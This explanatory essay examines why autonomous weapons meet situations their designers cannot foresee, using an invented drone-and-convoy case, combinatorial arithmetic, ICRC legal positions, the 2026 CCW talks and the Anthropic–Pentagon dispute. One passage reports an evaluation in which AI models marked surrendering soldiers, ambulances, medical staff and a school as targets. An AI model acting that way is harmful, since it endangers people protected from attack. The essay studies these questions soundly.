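# Autonomous weapons and unforeseen combinations of events: what designers cannot anticipate, how systems might cope, and who is accountable

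## Why designers cannot list every situation an autonomous weapon will meet

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades. The best known is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that finds and shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft. It entered service in 1980, according to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Some loitering weapons, a cross between a missile and a drone, are also autonomous. They stay in the air over an area until a radar signal gives them a target. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a count of 49 autonomous weapons. Most of them protected ships, bases or territory from incoming projectiles, in places with few civilians.

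The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes a trend towards fewer limits on where, and against what, armed forces may use autonomous weapons. A weapon used on a road with traffic meets many more kinds of situation than one used on the open sea, and its designers cannot provide for all of them beforehand. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research, already listed "emergent, unexpected behavior" alongside malfunction among the risks.

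People disagree about how to respond to this problem. One proposal is to ban weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, and a milder one is to restrict them to conditions their designers foresaw. Some engineers would rather build machines that react sensibly to unforeseen situations. Others think the fair test is to compare the weapons with human soldiers in the same circumstances.

States argue about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. The treaty's group of governmental experts agreed by consensus on a description of these weapons on 4 September 2026, as the group's chair told the committee preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November, the conference gave the experts two years to develop an international instrument but did not authorize them to negotiate a binding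 treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### From sensor data to a strike

Roboticists describe an autonomous machine as one that senses, thinks and acts in a loop. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, control software processes the data, and the machine acts on the result without further human intervention. The ICRC found in 2019 that existing autonomous weapons generally run simple rule-based software. The software compares the sensor data with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as indicating a target. For a weapon that hunts radars, the profile may be a particular radio signature. If the data match the profile and any other conditions set by people are met, the weapon engages.

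Before launch, designers choose the sensors and write the matching software, designers and operators together set the target profile, and whoever activates the weapon decides where it goes and for how long. Nobody decides in advance which object will produce the match, or exactly when and where. Sari describes this as a division of labour in which the operator picks a category of targets and the weapon finds a member of it, so selecting targets is partly a human act even in a fully autonomous system. In his view, the legal duty to verify a target applies to the specific object the weapon is about to hit, so nobody can fully discharge that duty when the weapon is activated.

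The experts in Geneva drew their boundary in much the same place. Shortly before they adopted their report, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said the group understood the description to cover a system that itself determines which objects within a class of targets to engage. The chair contrasted this with a specific group that the personnel have picked out themselves, such as one particular formation. Whether the description covers a system depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its makers built it for.

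A weapon can be reliable without being predictable. The ICRC defines reliability as how consistently a system functions as intended, and predictability, in its broad sense, as knowledge of what will result from using the system in a given setting. A loitering weapon that always detects the right kind of radar signal and flies to its source is very reliable, but its user still doesn't know which radar it will attack or whether a family is sheltering next door. A July 2026 draft of the experts' report required autonomous weapons to have both qualities. The adopted version removed the references to them, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

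### An invented example: the drone and the convoy

Suppose a commander sends a drone to find and strike radar vehicles in a stretch of countryside. This is a relatively favourable assignment for an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) counts military radars among "military objectives by nature". Such objects are much less likely to have civilian protection at the time of the strike than, for example, a bus that carried soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon.

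The drone's designers have thought about three difficulties.

- An enemy may jam satellite navigation. In that case the drone fixes its position by comparing its camera picture with a map.
- Smoke may hide the ground. Satellite navigation then still shows whether the drone is over a road that aid agencies have told the military they will use, and on such a road it holds fire.
- An aid convoy may drive past with an antenna mast on one of its trucks. The camera picks out the emblem on the roof, and the truck's position on a notified road gives a second reason to hold fire.

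One afternoon all three happen at once. Jamming cuts off satellite positioning. Smoke blocks the view of the camera, which the weapon needed both to navigate without satellites and to read the emblem. The only sensor still returning usable data detects a vehicle with a tall mast in roughly the right area, which matches the target profile.

No part has broken, and each safeguard works under the condition it was designed for, but each also depends on something that one of the other conditions removes. The ICRC's reassurance about radars doesn't help either, because it concerns whether a radar is a lawful target, while the question here is whether the object on the road is a radar.

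### Three kinds of unforeseen situation

The convoy case is an *unforeseen combination*, in which conditions that designers may have considered individually occur together in a way that they did not consider. An *unforeseen condition* is a feature of the environment that they did not consider at all. For example, relief agencies might start to bring in a new kind of mobile telephone mast, first sold two years after the drone left the factory. The designers could not have considered this mast because it did not exist when they designed the drone. An adversary can also create conditions on purpose. An enemy who has worked out which sensors the drone's safeguards depend on can make sensors fail together in a combination that defeats those safeguards.

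These problems call for different remedies. More research into the places where the weapon will operate should reveal some of the conditions that nobody had considered. It helps much less with combinations, because the designers have already listed every component and lack only the time to check all the ways they can combine. Estimates of frequency are not much use against an adversary, because a combination that chance would produce once in several thousand missions will occur as often as an enemy can cause it and finds it worthwhile. Real cases can involve more than one of these problems. The jamming over the convoy is part of a combination but also an enemy's work, though the enemy may only have wanted to protect its own radars.

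*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives a more formal definition of "unexpected". An object, event or state is unexpected for a given system if the system has no representation of the concept to which it belongs, or has one but cannot connect the two at run time. The new telephone mast meets the first condition. The convoy meets the second, because the drone's software contains the concept of an aid convoy but cannot link this truck to it in smoke and jamming.

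The same paper warns that a program that can record an object only as a member of a known class will tend to put a strange object in the wrong class or drop it. In the convoy case, the software makes both errors, dropping the emblem and classifying the mast as "radar".

### Five reasons why prediction stays incomplete

Marron and colleagues give five reasons why engineers cannot predict everything that a civilian machine, such as a self-driving car or a robot that carries supplies around a hospital, will encounter. They argue for these reasons but do not test them. The reasons are still clear enough to judge on their merits, and most apply somewhat more strongly to weapons.

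People keep inventing things after a system enters service. Updates could account for these inventions, but Marron and colleagues point out that owners may not install an update even when one exists. A weapon can also sit in a depot for years before anyone uses it, and its information about the world is then as old as its last update.

To save time and money, developers also deliberately ignore some of the less likely events and count on something else to deal with them, such as help from people nearby. This is often reasonable for a delivery robot stuck behind a cardboard box in a corridor, but not for a drone over hostile ground that has lost its radio link. Of the five reasons, a bigger budget would weaken this one most, because developers choose what to leave out. But they usually judge an event unlikely by considering it alone, which can be badly misleading, as the arithmetic below shows.

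Successful products travel, and some will end up in places that their developners never studied.

The ICRC also observes that predictability depends on the environment as well as the machine, so a system that functions predictably in one place may stop doing so when conditions there change or when someone uses it elsewhere. Test results from a desert range are therefore weak evidence of how the system will behave in a river delta.

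Deliberate attack is the reason that differs most between hospital robots and autonomous weapons, because a weapon has an enemy from its first day of use, while a hospital robot may never meet a saboteur. Marron and colleagues say that criminals, hackers and foreign bodies will look for a system's vulnerabilities, which are "by definition" the things its developers did not prepare for. That is a little too strong, since developers sometimes know about a weakness and ship the product anyway.

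The remaining reason is the number of possible combinations. A rich environment contains many variables and actors, and simple arithmetic shows that the number of ways they can combine grows exponentially. Even the most sophisticated testing and verification tools cannot analyse every combination. Marron and colleagues make this point, but they still propose design principles for handling surprises on first encounter.

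### Counting the combinations

Suppose designers list 20 conditions, such as smoke and jamming, each of which is either present or absent. Each added condition doubles the number of possible situations, so 20 conditions give 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576. A simulator that spent one minute on each situation would run for about two years. With 30 conditions, there would be 1,073,741,824 situations, and the same simulator would need about two thousand years. Real conditions also come in degrees. If each of the 20 could be absent, slight or severe, there would be roughly 3.5 billion situations.

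Nearly all of these situations are too improbable to matter individually, but together they can be common. If each of the 20 conditions is present on 5% of missions, independently of the others, the chance that none is present is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 35.8%, and the chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95<sup>19</sup>, or 37.7%. Two or more therefore coincide on about 26% of missions. There are 190 possible pairs, so the chance of exactly two conditions is 190 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> × 0.95<sup>18</sup>, or 18.9%, which leaves about 7.5% for three or more.

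So a force that flies a thousand missions should expect about 75 of them to involve three or more of the conditions at once. Any particular trio, such as jamming, smoke and a convoy with a mast, occurs on only 0.05<sup>3</sup> of missions, or one in 8,000, but there are 1,140 such trios. A designer could defensibly dismiss each trio as too rare to plan for, yet the weapon would still meet at least one of them on about one mission in thirteen.

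Independence is a convenient assumption, and war does not respect it. An attack brings smoke, jamming and fleeing civilians, all in the same hour and for the same reason. To see what this does to the figures, keep every condition at 5% overall but divide the missions into two sorts. On one mission in ten there is an attack under way, and each condition is present with a probability of 32%. On the other nine it is present with a probability of 2%. (The numbers are invented; a tenth of 32% plus nine tenths of 2% comes to 5%.)

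| Conditions present on a mission | If independent | If clustered around attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 60.1% |
| Two or more | 26.4% | 15.3% |
| Three or more | 7.5% | 10.4% |
| Five or more | 0.26% | 8.2% |

When conditions cluster, small coincidences become rarer and large ones more common. Five or more conditions occur together about thirty times as often, even though no single condition is more common. The three conditions in the convoy example occur together in about one mission in 300, instead of one in 8,000. Uneventful missions also become more frequent, so a force may fly for weeks without trouble and become more confident in the weapon than those weeks justify.

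No team can examine every situation, but that does not mean every unexamined situation is dangerous. A single rule can cover many combinations. For example, holding fire whenever satellite navigation fails covers half of the million. Many conditions also do not affect each other, so a weapon that copes with each separately will cope with both together. The dangerous combinations are those in which the conditions interact, as when jamming disables the remedy for smoke.

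Evidence is needed to establish how many conditions interact, and how many do so at a time. If only a few do, testers can use a technique called a covering array, which requires few tests. Sweeping rules also have drawbacks. If a drone holds fire whenever its satellite navigation fails, any enemy with a jammer can stop it from firing. Designers will therefore feel pressure to add exceptions, and each exception brings back some of the combinations that the rule had removed.

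### The same limit in law and in logic

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this problem for legislators, who cannot write rules that settle every case in advance. He argued that we could provide for everything beforehand if the world had a finite number of features and we knew them all and every way they could combine, but that our world is not like this. Even in Hart's simpler world, going through the situations one by one would probably be hard, because twenty on/off conditions produce more than a million combinations.

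Hart thought that rule-makers are handicapped both by ignorance of future facts and by partly unsettled aims. For example, rule-makers who ban vehicles from a park might be thinking of cars and buses. Then a child arrives in an electric toy car. Because the rule-makers had not pictured this, they had never decided whether they cared more about quiet in the park or the child's enjoyment. Somebody now has to decide, and the decision makes the rule's purpose more definite.

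This second handicap also applies to target profiles. The drone's profile expresses the aim of hitting radars. It does not specify how much risk to an aid convoy is acceptable to hit a radar when the drone can confirm neither its position nor the emblem, because the designers never imagined having to choose under those conditions. In law, officials and courts make the choice when the case comes up. When a drone matches a target to its profile, no person makes that choice before the strike unless the designers have provided for one to do so.

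Hart's point is closely related to what artificial intelligence researchers call the qualification problem, which John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, named in the late 1970s. One of his favourite examples, used in a 1980 paper on a form of reasoning he called circumscription, is crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat will get you across provided that it has oars, the oars are unbroken and fit the rowlocks, there is no leak, and so on. However long the list becomes, a reader can always think of another qualification.

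McCarthy dealt with this by letting a program assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has, and withdraw its conclusion if a new fact overturns it. People reason this way all the time, and it mostly serves them well. A rower who finds a leak ten metres out, for example, can turn back. The drone over the convoy makes the same kind of inference when it classifies a vehicle with a tall mast as a radar because nothing in its data counts against that. But the fact that would overturn this conclusion may arrive a minute later, when the smoke clears and the drone has already struck.

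## The case for prohibiting weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The rule is part of customary law, so it binds even states that have not signed the relevant treaties. Advocates of a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons build their argument on this rule.

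1. People who launch an attack must be able to anticipate its effects and limit them as IHL requires.
2. Some autonomous weapons will meet situations that nobody foresaw.
3. In those situations, the users cannot anticipate the weapon's effects well enough to satisfy the first premise.
4. Therefore nobody may use those weapons.

The first premise is uncontroversial in this general form, and the second is hard to deny for a weapon that has to cope with traffic, weather and an enemy. The argument depends mainly on the third premise, and whether that premise is true depends on what "well enough" means.

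No attacker knows everything an attack will do. If the law required certainty, the third premise would be true of every autonomous weapon, but also of every howitzer, and no army could lawfully fire one. A standard of reasonable foresight makes the first premise sensible, but advocates of prohibition must then show that the users of particular weapons fall short of it. The argument is invalid if it uses the strict standard in one premise and the lenient one in the other.

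### What a user must know before launch

The ICRC (2021) called for new binding rules in May of that year, having earlier left open what form the limits should take. It recommended prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and regulating all others.

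The ICRC set out its full legal reasoning in a position paper issued in October 2025 and updated that December. The duties in IHL fall on human beings, who cannot hand them to a machine, so the user must make the legal assessment before activating the weapon. The ICRC concludes that an attack begins when somebody activates the weapon. At that moment, the user must be satisfied that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

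The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. But if an attack began only when the weapon found a target, no person would be there to make the assessment when it was due.

This standard is demanding, but it doesn't require certainty. Users have to account for relevant changes in circumstances that are "reasonably foreseeable". Whether this excuses them for coincidences that nobody foresaw depends on which of two prohibitions applies.

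One prohibition covers weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which lawyers judge by their normal or expected circumstances of use. The ICRC includes any weapon so opaque that its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, because using it would be "tantamount to blind firing". The rule does not easily cover an unforeseen combination of events in an otherwise well-understood weapon, because such a combination is not a normal or expected circumstance.

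The other prohibition covers indiscriminate attacks, in which someone indiscriminately uses a weapon that could be lawful elsewhere. One of the ICRC's examples is a user who activates a weapon against military vehicles without knowing whether, and which, other objects could trigger it. Not knowing what could trigger the weapon is enough to make the attack indiscriminate, even if the user did not foresee any particular accident.

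In the convoy example, the commander could not have predicted the coincidence, but the designers knew that a mast could resemble a radar and relied on the camera and satellite navigation to prevent mistakes. The ICRC holds that users must understand how weather and enemy countermeasures affect a weapon's sensors, and that technical safeguards alone do not fulfil the duty to take precautions. On that view, a commander who never asked what the drone would do if both safeguards failed launched it without knowing what could trigger a strike.

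This is the most persuasive version of the third premise because it relies on awareness of one's own ignorance rather than foresight of the event. A defender of the drone could still say that the commander knew the odds. Perhaps trials had shown that one mission in ten thousand ends in a wrongful strike, and the commander judged that risk acceptable.

The ICRC's remarks on swarms, groups of machines that coordinate with one another, suggest that it would reject this defence. It says that complex swarms may be predictable only as probabilities based on the inputs that people anticipate, and finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could then reasonably anticipate their effects. This is a judgement about how much foresight is enough. Artillery officers also work with probabilities, and they might fairly ask why the ICRC sets the threshold there.

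### Why the ICRC would also rule out human targets

When the target is a person, the unforeseen combination can involve that person's own actions and motives. The ICRC's position paper describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. He keeps his protection from attack if he means to sell them, but if he means to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in the hostilities and loses that protection for as long as he does so. The theft could look the same to a sensor in either case.

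Surrender is no easier to write into a target profile. States disagree even on what a white flag means. Belgium and France, among others, take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises his hands may produce much the same sensor data as one about to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards enemy lines for help. A lawful target can become a protected person within seconds, long after the user assessed the target at launch.

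The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violating international humanitarian law. It adds that using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors, and so breach the rule against denying quarter.

In 2021 the ICRC argued that a machine process should not decide who lives and who dies, because this reduces a human life to sensor data. It also argued that removing people from the decision removes the possibility of restraint, since a soldier may decline to shoot even when shooting would be lawful. Both objections would apply even if the user could predict every strike, which explains why the ICRC wants a separate prohibition on using autonomous weapons against people instead of relying on the one for unpredictable weapons.

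In August 2026, the ICRC asked states to add a prohibition on autonomous weapons made to target people to the draft under discussion at the CCW. Its proposed wording covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and weapons with a target profile that otherwise represents people. The draft already prohibited using weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit, and the ICRC urged states to keep that prohibition. In its working paper, the ICRC also warned that police forces might adopt weapons made to target people, and that armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify them.

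Campaigners share much of this reasoning. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) also listed algorithmic bias among the dangers, along with lost accountability and damage to human dignity. Bias is an important addition because it can be entirely predictable. A weapon that consistently mistook members of one ethnic group for fighters would behave as it had in tests, so a ban on only unpredictable weapons might not cover it. The statement gives no evidence of how large this danger is.

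The three organisations also want states to act before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. The ICRC's position paper gives some historical support for acting early. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in the 1990s before armies had fielded them, and the ICRC counts these among the most successful bans. The comparison is imperfect because armed forces have had some autonomous weapons for decades. It applies better to autonomous weapons that target people, since in 2021 the ICRC knew of none in use apart from anti-personnel landmines.

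### Which of these problems could better engineering solve?

Advocates of prohibition sometimes mean that no design could make these weapons acceptable, and sometimes only that no present design does. Engineers might answer the second claim with a better design, but not the first.

The ICRC comes closest to the claim in principle when it says that some unpredictability is inherent in all autonomous weapons, because their users do not choose the specific target. Better sensors or software would not remove this unpredictability, because leaving the target unspecified is what makes a weapon autonomous. The ICRC would still permit autonomous weapons with sufficiently predictable effects, under strict limits and only against objects.

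Machine learning software derives its rules from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote, which makes it very hard for people to explain or predict what a system will do. Research might one day make such systems easier to understand, and the objection to weapons that are opaque in this way would then be much weaker.

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist of technology, made a related argument about systems that keep learning after deployment. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) accepted that only a law of physics is absolutely predictable and that everything else is a matter of degree, but argued that only exhaustive testing can establish whether a complex adaptive system will behave in uncertain ways. Each repair or new feature may also change the system's behaviour in ways that only further testing can reveal.

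A system that learns in the field raises this problem continually, because each task or strategy it learns may change how it behaves. Learning can even change the algorithm that processes the information. Test results may therefore no longer describe the system within days. Wallach concluded that retesting constantly learning systems is impossible and that putting them on a battlefield is "foolhardy".

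This argument seems right for a weapon that rewrites its own targeting rules during a mission. The ICRC reaches a similar result from the law. It holds that states must conduct a new legal review whenever learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets, so such a weapon would need a new review during the mission.

Designers can avoid this problem, however, by stopping the learning before they issue the weapon, collecting data from missions, training a new version at base and testing it before anyone uses it. Wallach would reply that no military can afford to keep retesting systems that it continually upgrades. That may be true, but the objection is about budgets, and a force that upgraded its weapons less often could afford the tests.

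Wallach also thought unpredictability matters more in weapons that can destroy more. He defined the risk of an event as its probability multiplied by its consequences, so a chance of error that states might tolerate in a machine gun would be intolerable in a ballistic missile. He wanted a broad prohibition with perhaps a few exceptions, and he thought it must cover autonomous submarines that can launch nuclear warheads. The ICRC's test for unpredictable weapons does not vary with how much a weapon can destroy.

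### Anthropic's claim about present technology

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, brought the claim about present technology to a wide audience. The US Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, was already using Claude for work such as intelligence analysis, but Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

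Amodei did not object in principle to fully autonomous weapons, which he wrote "may prove critical for our national defense". But he wrote that without proper oversight they could not be relied on to show the judgement that trained troops exercise every day. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

Amodei did not describe the failures he had in mind. His statement does not include unpredictable behaviour in novel situations, which is probably the first explanation engineers would give. His claim is about large AI models, so it does not directly apply to the simple rule-based software in weapons such as Phalanx.

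Later testing gave the claim some support. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, the evaluation firm Vals AI asked current models to mark military targets in computer-generated battlefield scenes. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering, and one of Anthropic's models marked ambulances and medical staff. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable".

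The researchers were partly measuring whether models would refuse the task, and they tested general-purpose models on still images, so the results are weak evidence of the error rate of a purpose-built weapon. The models also differed greatly. In satellite photographs of a school beside a military compound, one of Anthropic's models marked the school in most of its responses, while OpenAI's models never did. Such a wide gap between models of the same period suggests that developers can correct at least some of these errors.

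The Pentagon's public answer was mostly about who should set the limits. It wanted to use the models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported a fuller reason that Michael gave in a television interview on 20 November. He said that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The department's suppliers include weapons developers, so he considers a product they cannot use for their work a supply chain risk. These statements don't address whether the models are reliable enough to select targets.

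In court, the department did make an argument about reliability. It worried that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic had the opposite worry, that a machine might strike when it shouldn't, and behaviour that nobody can anticipate could lead to either failure.

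The legal dispute remains open. In March 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. In August, a federal court in California struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public statements. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The appeals court found the department's concern reasonable, but that finding does not settle whether Claude could safely control a weapon.

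On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely.

By September, the department had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). But not all of its other suppliers have dropped the restriction. OpenAI says its contracts with the department do not allow its technology to be used to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*).

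### Artillery, mines and soldiers are unpredictable too

The hardest objection for advocates of prohibition is that war has always had effects nobody could fully anticipate. Shells drift in the wind, mines explode under whoever steps on them, and soldiers panic or lose their tempers. According to this objection, if the law tolerates all this, it cannot single out autonomous weapons for being unpredictable.

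The usual reply is that a gunner chooses the target, time and place of a strike, while an autonomous weapon leaves them open. The gunner's shell may miss, but it lands near a point that a person picked, within about a minute of firing. The gunner may not know who is inside the building, but knows which building it is and so can ask about it.

To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose a shell lands within 100 metres of its aim point one minute after firing. The gunner has to consider about 0.03 square kilometres for one minute. The user of a drone that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours has to consider 12,000 square kilometre-minutes, or about 380,000 times as much. This ratio compares the area and time each user must assess in advance. It does not measure danger, because the shell can harm anything within its blast, while the drone leaves almost everything it flies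 over untouched.

Mines are a bad example for the objectors. The user of a mine also does not know who will trigger it or when, and the ICRC classes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. States first tried restricting mines through a 1980 protocol, which they tightened in 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could stay active. An overwhelming majority of states decided that this was not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997, but they did not ban anti-vehicle mines. The precedent therefore supports prohibiting weapons that people trigger, but gives much less support for prohibiting others.

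Soldiers are a better example, and the usual reply does not work against it. A commander who sends out a patrol doesn't know whom it will shoot, or when, or where. But the patrol differs from the drone because its members are themselves bound by IHL and can judge each situation as they meet it, so the commander does not have to judge every shot in advance. Because the drone has no legal duties, the person who launched it must make the whole assessment.

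In 2021 the ICRC rejected comparisons between machines and people, such as the argument someone might make that the drone would make fewer mistakes than the patrol. It argued that the proper comparison is between people who choose the specific targets of their weapons and people who don't, and that the second group will find it harder to anticipate the effects. That is plausible if everything else is equal. But the ICRC offered no measurements, and a frightened crew that chooses its own target can also choose wrongly.

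The reply about target, time and place also supports a weaker conclusion than some advocates want. Phalanx leaves all three open too, since its crew doesn't know which missile will arrive, when, or from what direction. The ICRC accepts that armed forces can use such weapons within strict limits, because very little except a missile is likely to trigger one at sea. Leaving these things open makes a weapon's effects harder to foresee, but how much harder depends on where the weapon operates, for how long and against what. If the drone's user confined it to one square kilometre for three minutes, the ratio of 380,000 would fall to about 95.

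## The case for confining weapons to conditions their designers foresaw

People who would rather restrict autonomous weapons than ban them want every such weapon to work in conditions as familiar as those Phalanx encounters at sea. They concede that designers cannot foresee every situation, so they propose using each weapon only in a narrow range of conditions that its designers and users know well.

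A system's *operating envelope* is the set of stated conditions, such as place, time, weather, targets and communications, for which engineers design and test it. Developers of self-driving cars call the same idea the "operational design domain". A company might run its robot taxis only on mapped streets in one city, below 60 kilometres an hour and never in snow. Its engineers then don't have to design the cars to drive in snow, but the company must get them off the road before snow falls.

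Each condition that an envelope rules out halves the number of combinations. Ruling out twelve of the twenty conditions in the earlier count reduces the total from about a million to 256, and the simulator would finish in a little over four hours instead of two years.

Suppose the commander in the convoy example sends the radar-hunting drone only over roadless desert, for one hour, in clear weather, with satellite navigation working and a single missile on board. The designers still have no answer to a convoy in smoke and jamming, but the drone is very unlikely to encounter one there.

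A force can enforce some of these conditions. A timer ends the flight after an hour, and a drone with one missile cannot strike twice. But nobody can control the weather or stop a convoy from taking a short cut across the desert. Conditions like these are only assumptions, which somebody has to check before launch and which may stop being true afterwards. A boundary on the map is only partly enforceable, because a drone that relies on satellite navigation to stay inside it may drift out when an enemy jams the signal.

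### The limits in the CCW experts' text

Diplomats have tried to define such limits in general terms. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the working draft that the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) had reached by December 2025. The experts kept revising the wording until they adopted their final report in September 2026, so the December text is a late draft of the limits.

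Under this draft, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. Measures to ensure this include limits on the types of target, the duration and geographical scope of the operation, and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself.

Limiting the types of target reduces the number of harmless things that could trigger a strike. Far fewer civilian objects resemble a warship than resemble a lorry. Limits on duration and area reduce how much the weapon encounters. A cap on engagements can stop the weapon from repeating a mistake, though it doesn't make the first one less likely. A drone that mistakes a relief agency's mast for a radar will probably do the same at the next mast.

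States should also ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in the field. Without this rule the other limits would have little effect, since a weapon that found no targets could enlarge its search area. "Significantly" is hard to define. The group's chair said when presenting a revised draft on 3 September that he now used "material" throughout, because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. A programmer would find "material" no easier to turn into code, and would still have to decide whether it is a material change if the drone shifts its search area by two kilometres to avoid a storm.

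Hours before the experts adopted their report, Türkiye said it understood the paragraph to allow autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised, as another United Nations transcript records. That is a natural reading, but it means that how much the paragraph permits depends on how wide the authorised parameters are.

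The draft's last safeguard is that states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone that cannot be recalled would satisfy the draft if it shut itself down when its time ran out, even if the operators had known for forty minutes that a convoy was on its way.

The December text would also have confined the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The ICRC understood the second limit to mean military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. In August 2026 it complained that the latest draft had dropped this limit. It asked states to restore it and to keep the detail of the remaining measures.

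None of these limits contains a number, though the CCW has set numbers before. Its 1996 rules on mines require that no more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in a thousand still work after 120 days. States could set those figures because those mines were fairly uniform. No single duration would suit both a ship's gun and a drone over a valley, which is a good reason to leave the number out of a general text, but somebody still has to set one for each weapon and mission.

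### What states decided in 2026

The experts reached consensus in September partly by cutting text from the draft. The chair deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Human Rights Watch said that Russia and the United States, among others, had weakened the text further. By its account, the final version leaves out ethical considerations and refers only to international humanitarian law, while the draft had covered all international law.

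The chair told the committee preparing the November review conference that the report still specified how people should exercise control and judgement, and listed measures for doing so. Austria was less satisfied. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the same meeting that a few delegations had brought partly fundamental changes at the last minute. It nevertheless wanted to use the text as the basis for negotiating a treaty, and warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would not settle the remaining disputes.

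Russia told the committee that it saw no convincing arguments for more restrictions or prohibitions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The United Kingdom and China were more guarded. The British delegation wanted a new mandate that built on the September consensus, and the Chinese wanted one that everybody could accept.

Before the conference opened in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States proposed instead to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed binding rules.

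A News reports that more than 95 countries spoke up for a treaty during the conference, according to the coalition Stop Killer Robots, and that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October, according to the ICRC. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single objector can block a proposal. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

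Under a compromise two-year mandate, the experts are to recommend in 2028 what legal form their instrument should take. It could be a binding protocol or another non-binding document. Supporters of a treaty could also take the matter to the General Assembly or negotiate among themselves, as states did over anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. A treaty made that way would not bind countries that stayed out, which might well include those with the most advanced weapons.

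### What the United States requires of its own forces

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The American guideline is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023.

The 2023 version required an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and geographical area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator, and to respect other relevant environmental and operational constraints. If it could not, it had to end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. A weapon can meet that second requirement only if it can detect when it is outside these limits, which is easy for a time limit but much harder for an environmental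 condition such as smoke.

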